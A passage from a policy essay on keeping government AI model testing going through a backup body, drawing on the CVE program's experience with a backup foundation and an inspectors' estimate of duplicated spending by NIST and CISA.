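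Planners can also make a withdrawal harder for officials to defend. The successor's mandate could last six months and cover only models already under test, so that nobody mistakes the successor for a permanent replacement. The start of the mandate could trigger a public notice to Congress listing the tests nobody is doing. Officials would then have to defend a specific gap, such as the lack of any classified biological testing, and couldn't just say that another body had taken over.

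CVE's experience suggests that a backup can also weaken once the main institution recovers. When the American funding became more secure, the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. Allor asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Auditors can add to the pressure to drop a backup. The Commerce Department's inspectors estimated that the overlap between NIST's and CISA's work on software flaws had wasted about $200,000 since May 2024. Their criticism was partly fair, because NIST was slow to use what CISA produced. But $200,000 over about two years is a low price for a working backup if the main agency has arranged to use it.
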